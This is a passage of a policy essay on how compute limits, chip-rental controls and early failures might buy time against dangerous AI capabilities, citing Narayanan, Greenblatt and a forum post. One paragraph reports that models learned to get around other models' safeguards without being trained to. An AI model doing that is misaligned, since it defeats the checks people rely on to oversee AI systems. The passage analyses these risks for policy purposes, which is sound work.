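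Narayanan's limit would also slow the economic effects of a breakthrough more reliably than it would slow an attack. An AI needs to learn how a company handles unusual orders to run the business, but not to break into its computers.

Limits on compute could give people more time. If Greenblatt is right that early versions of the method would be very inefficient, only the owners of large clusters could use them at first, and controls on data centres would work until the method became more efficient.

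Early failures could also serve as a warning, as they did in 2026, when incidents that killed nobody led two rival companies to pause some of their training. But the forum post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* points out that people may not notice a dangerous ability if they aren't looking for it. For instance, models became fairly good at getting around other models' safeguards without being trained specifically to do so. The post adds that an AI good at AI research could suddenly produce a system with many dangerous abilities.

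On the day of publication, nobody would know whether the method still needed weeks of work or years. A government that waited to find out might use up the whole buffer. If it stopped large chip rentals to unknown customers for a month and the method turned out to be harmless, some businesses would lose a month's work. It couldn't do this often, because many papers claim large savings and most of the alarms would be false.
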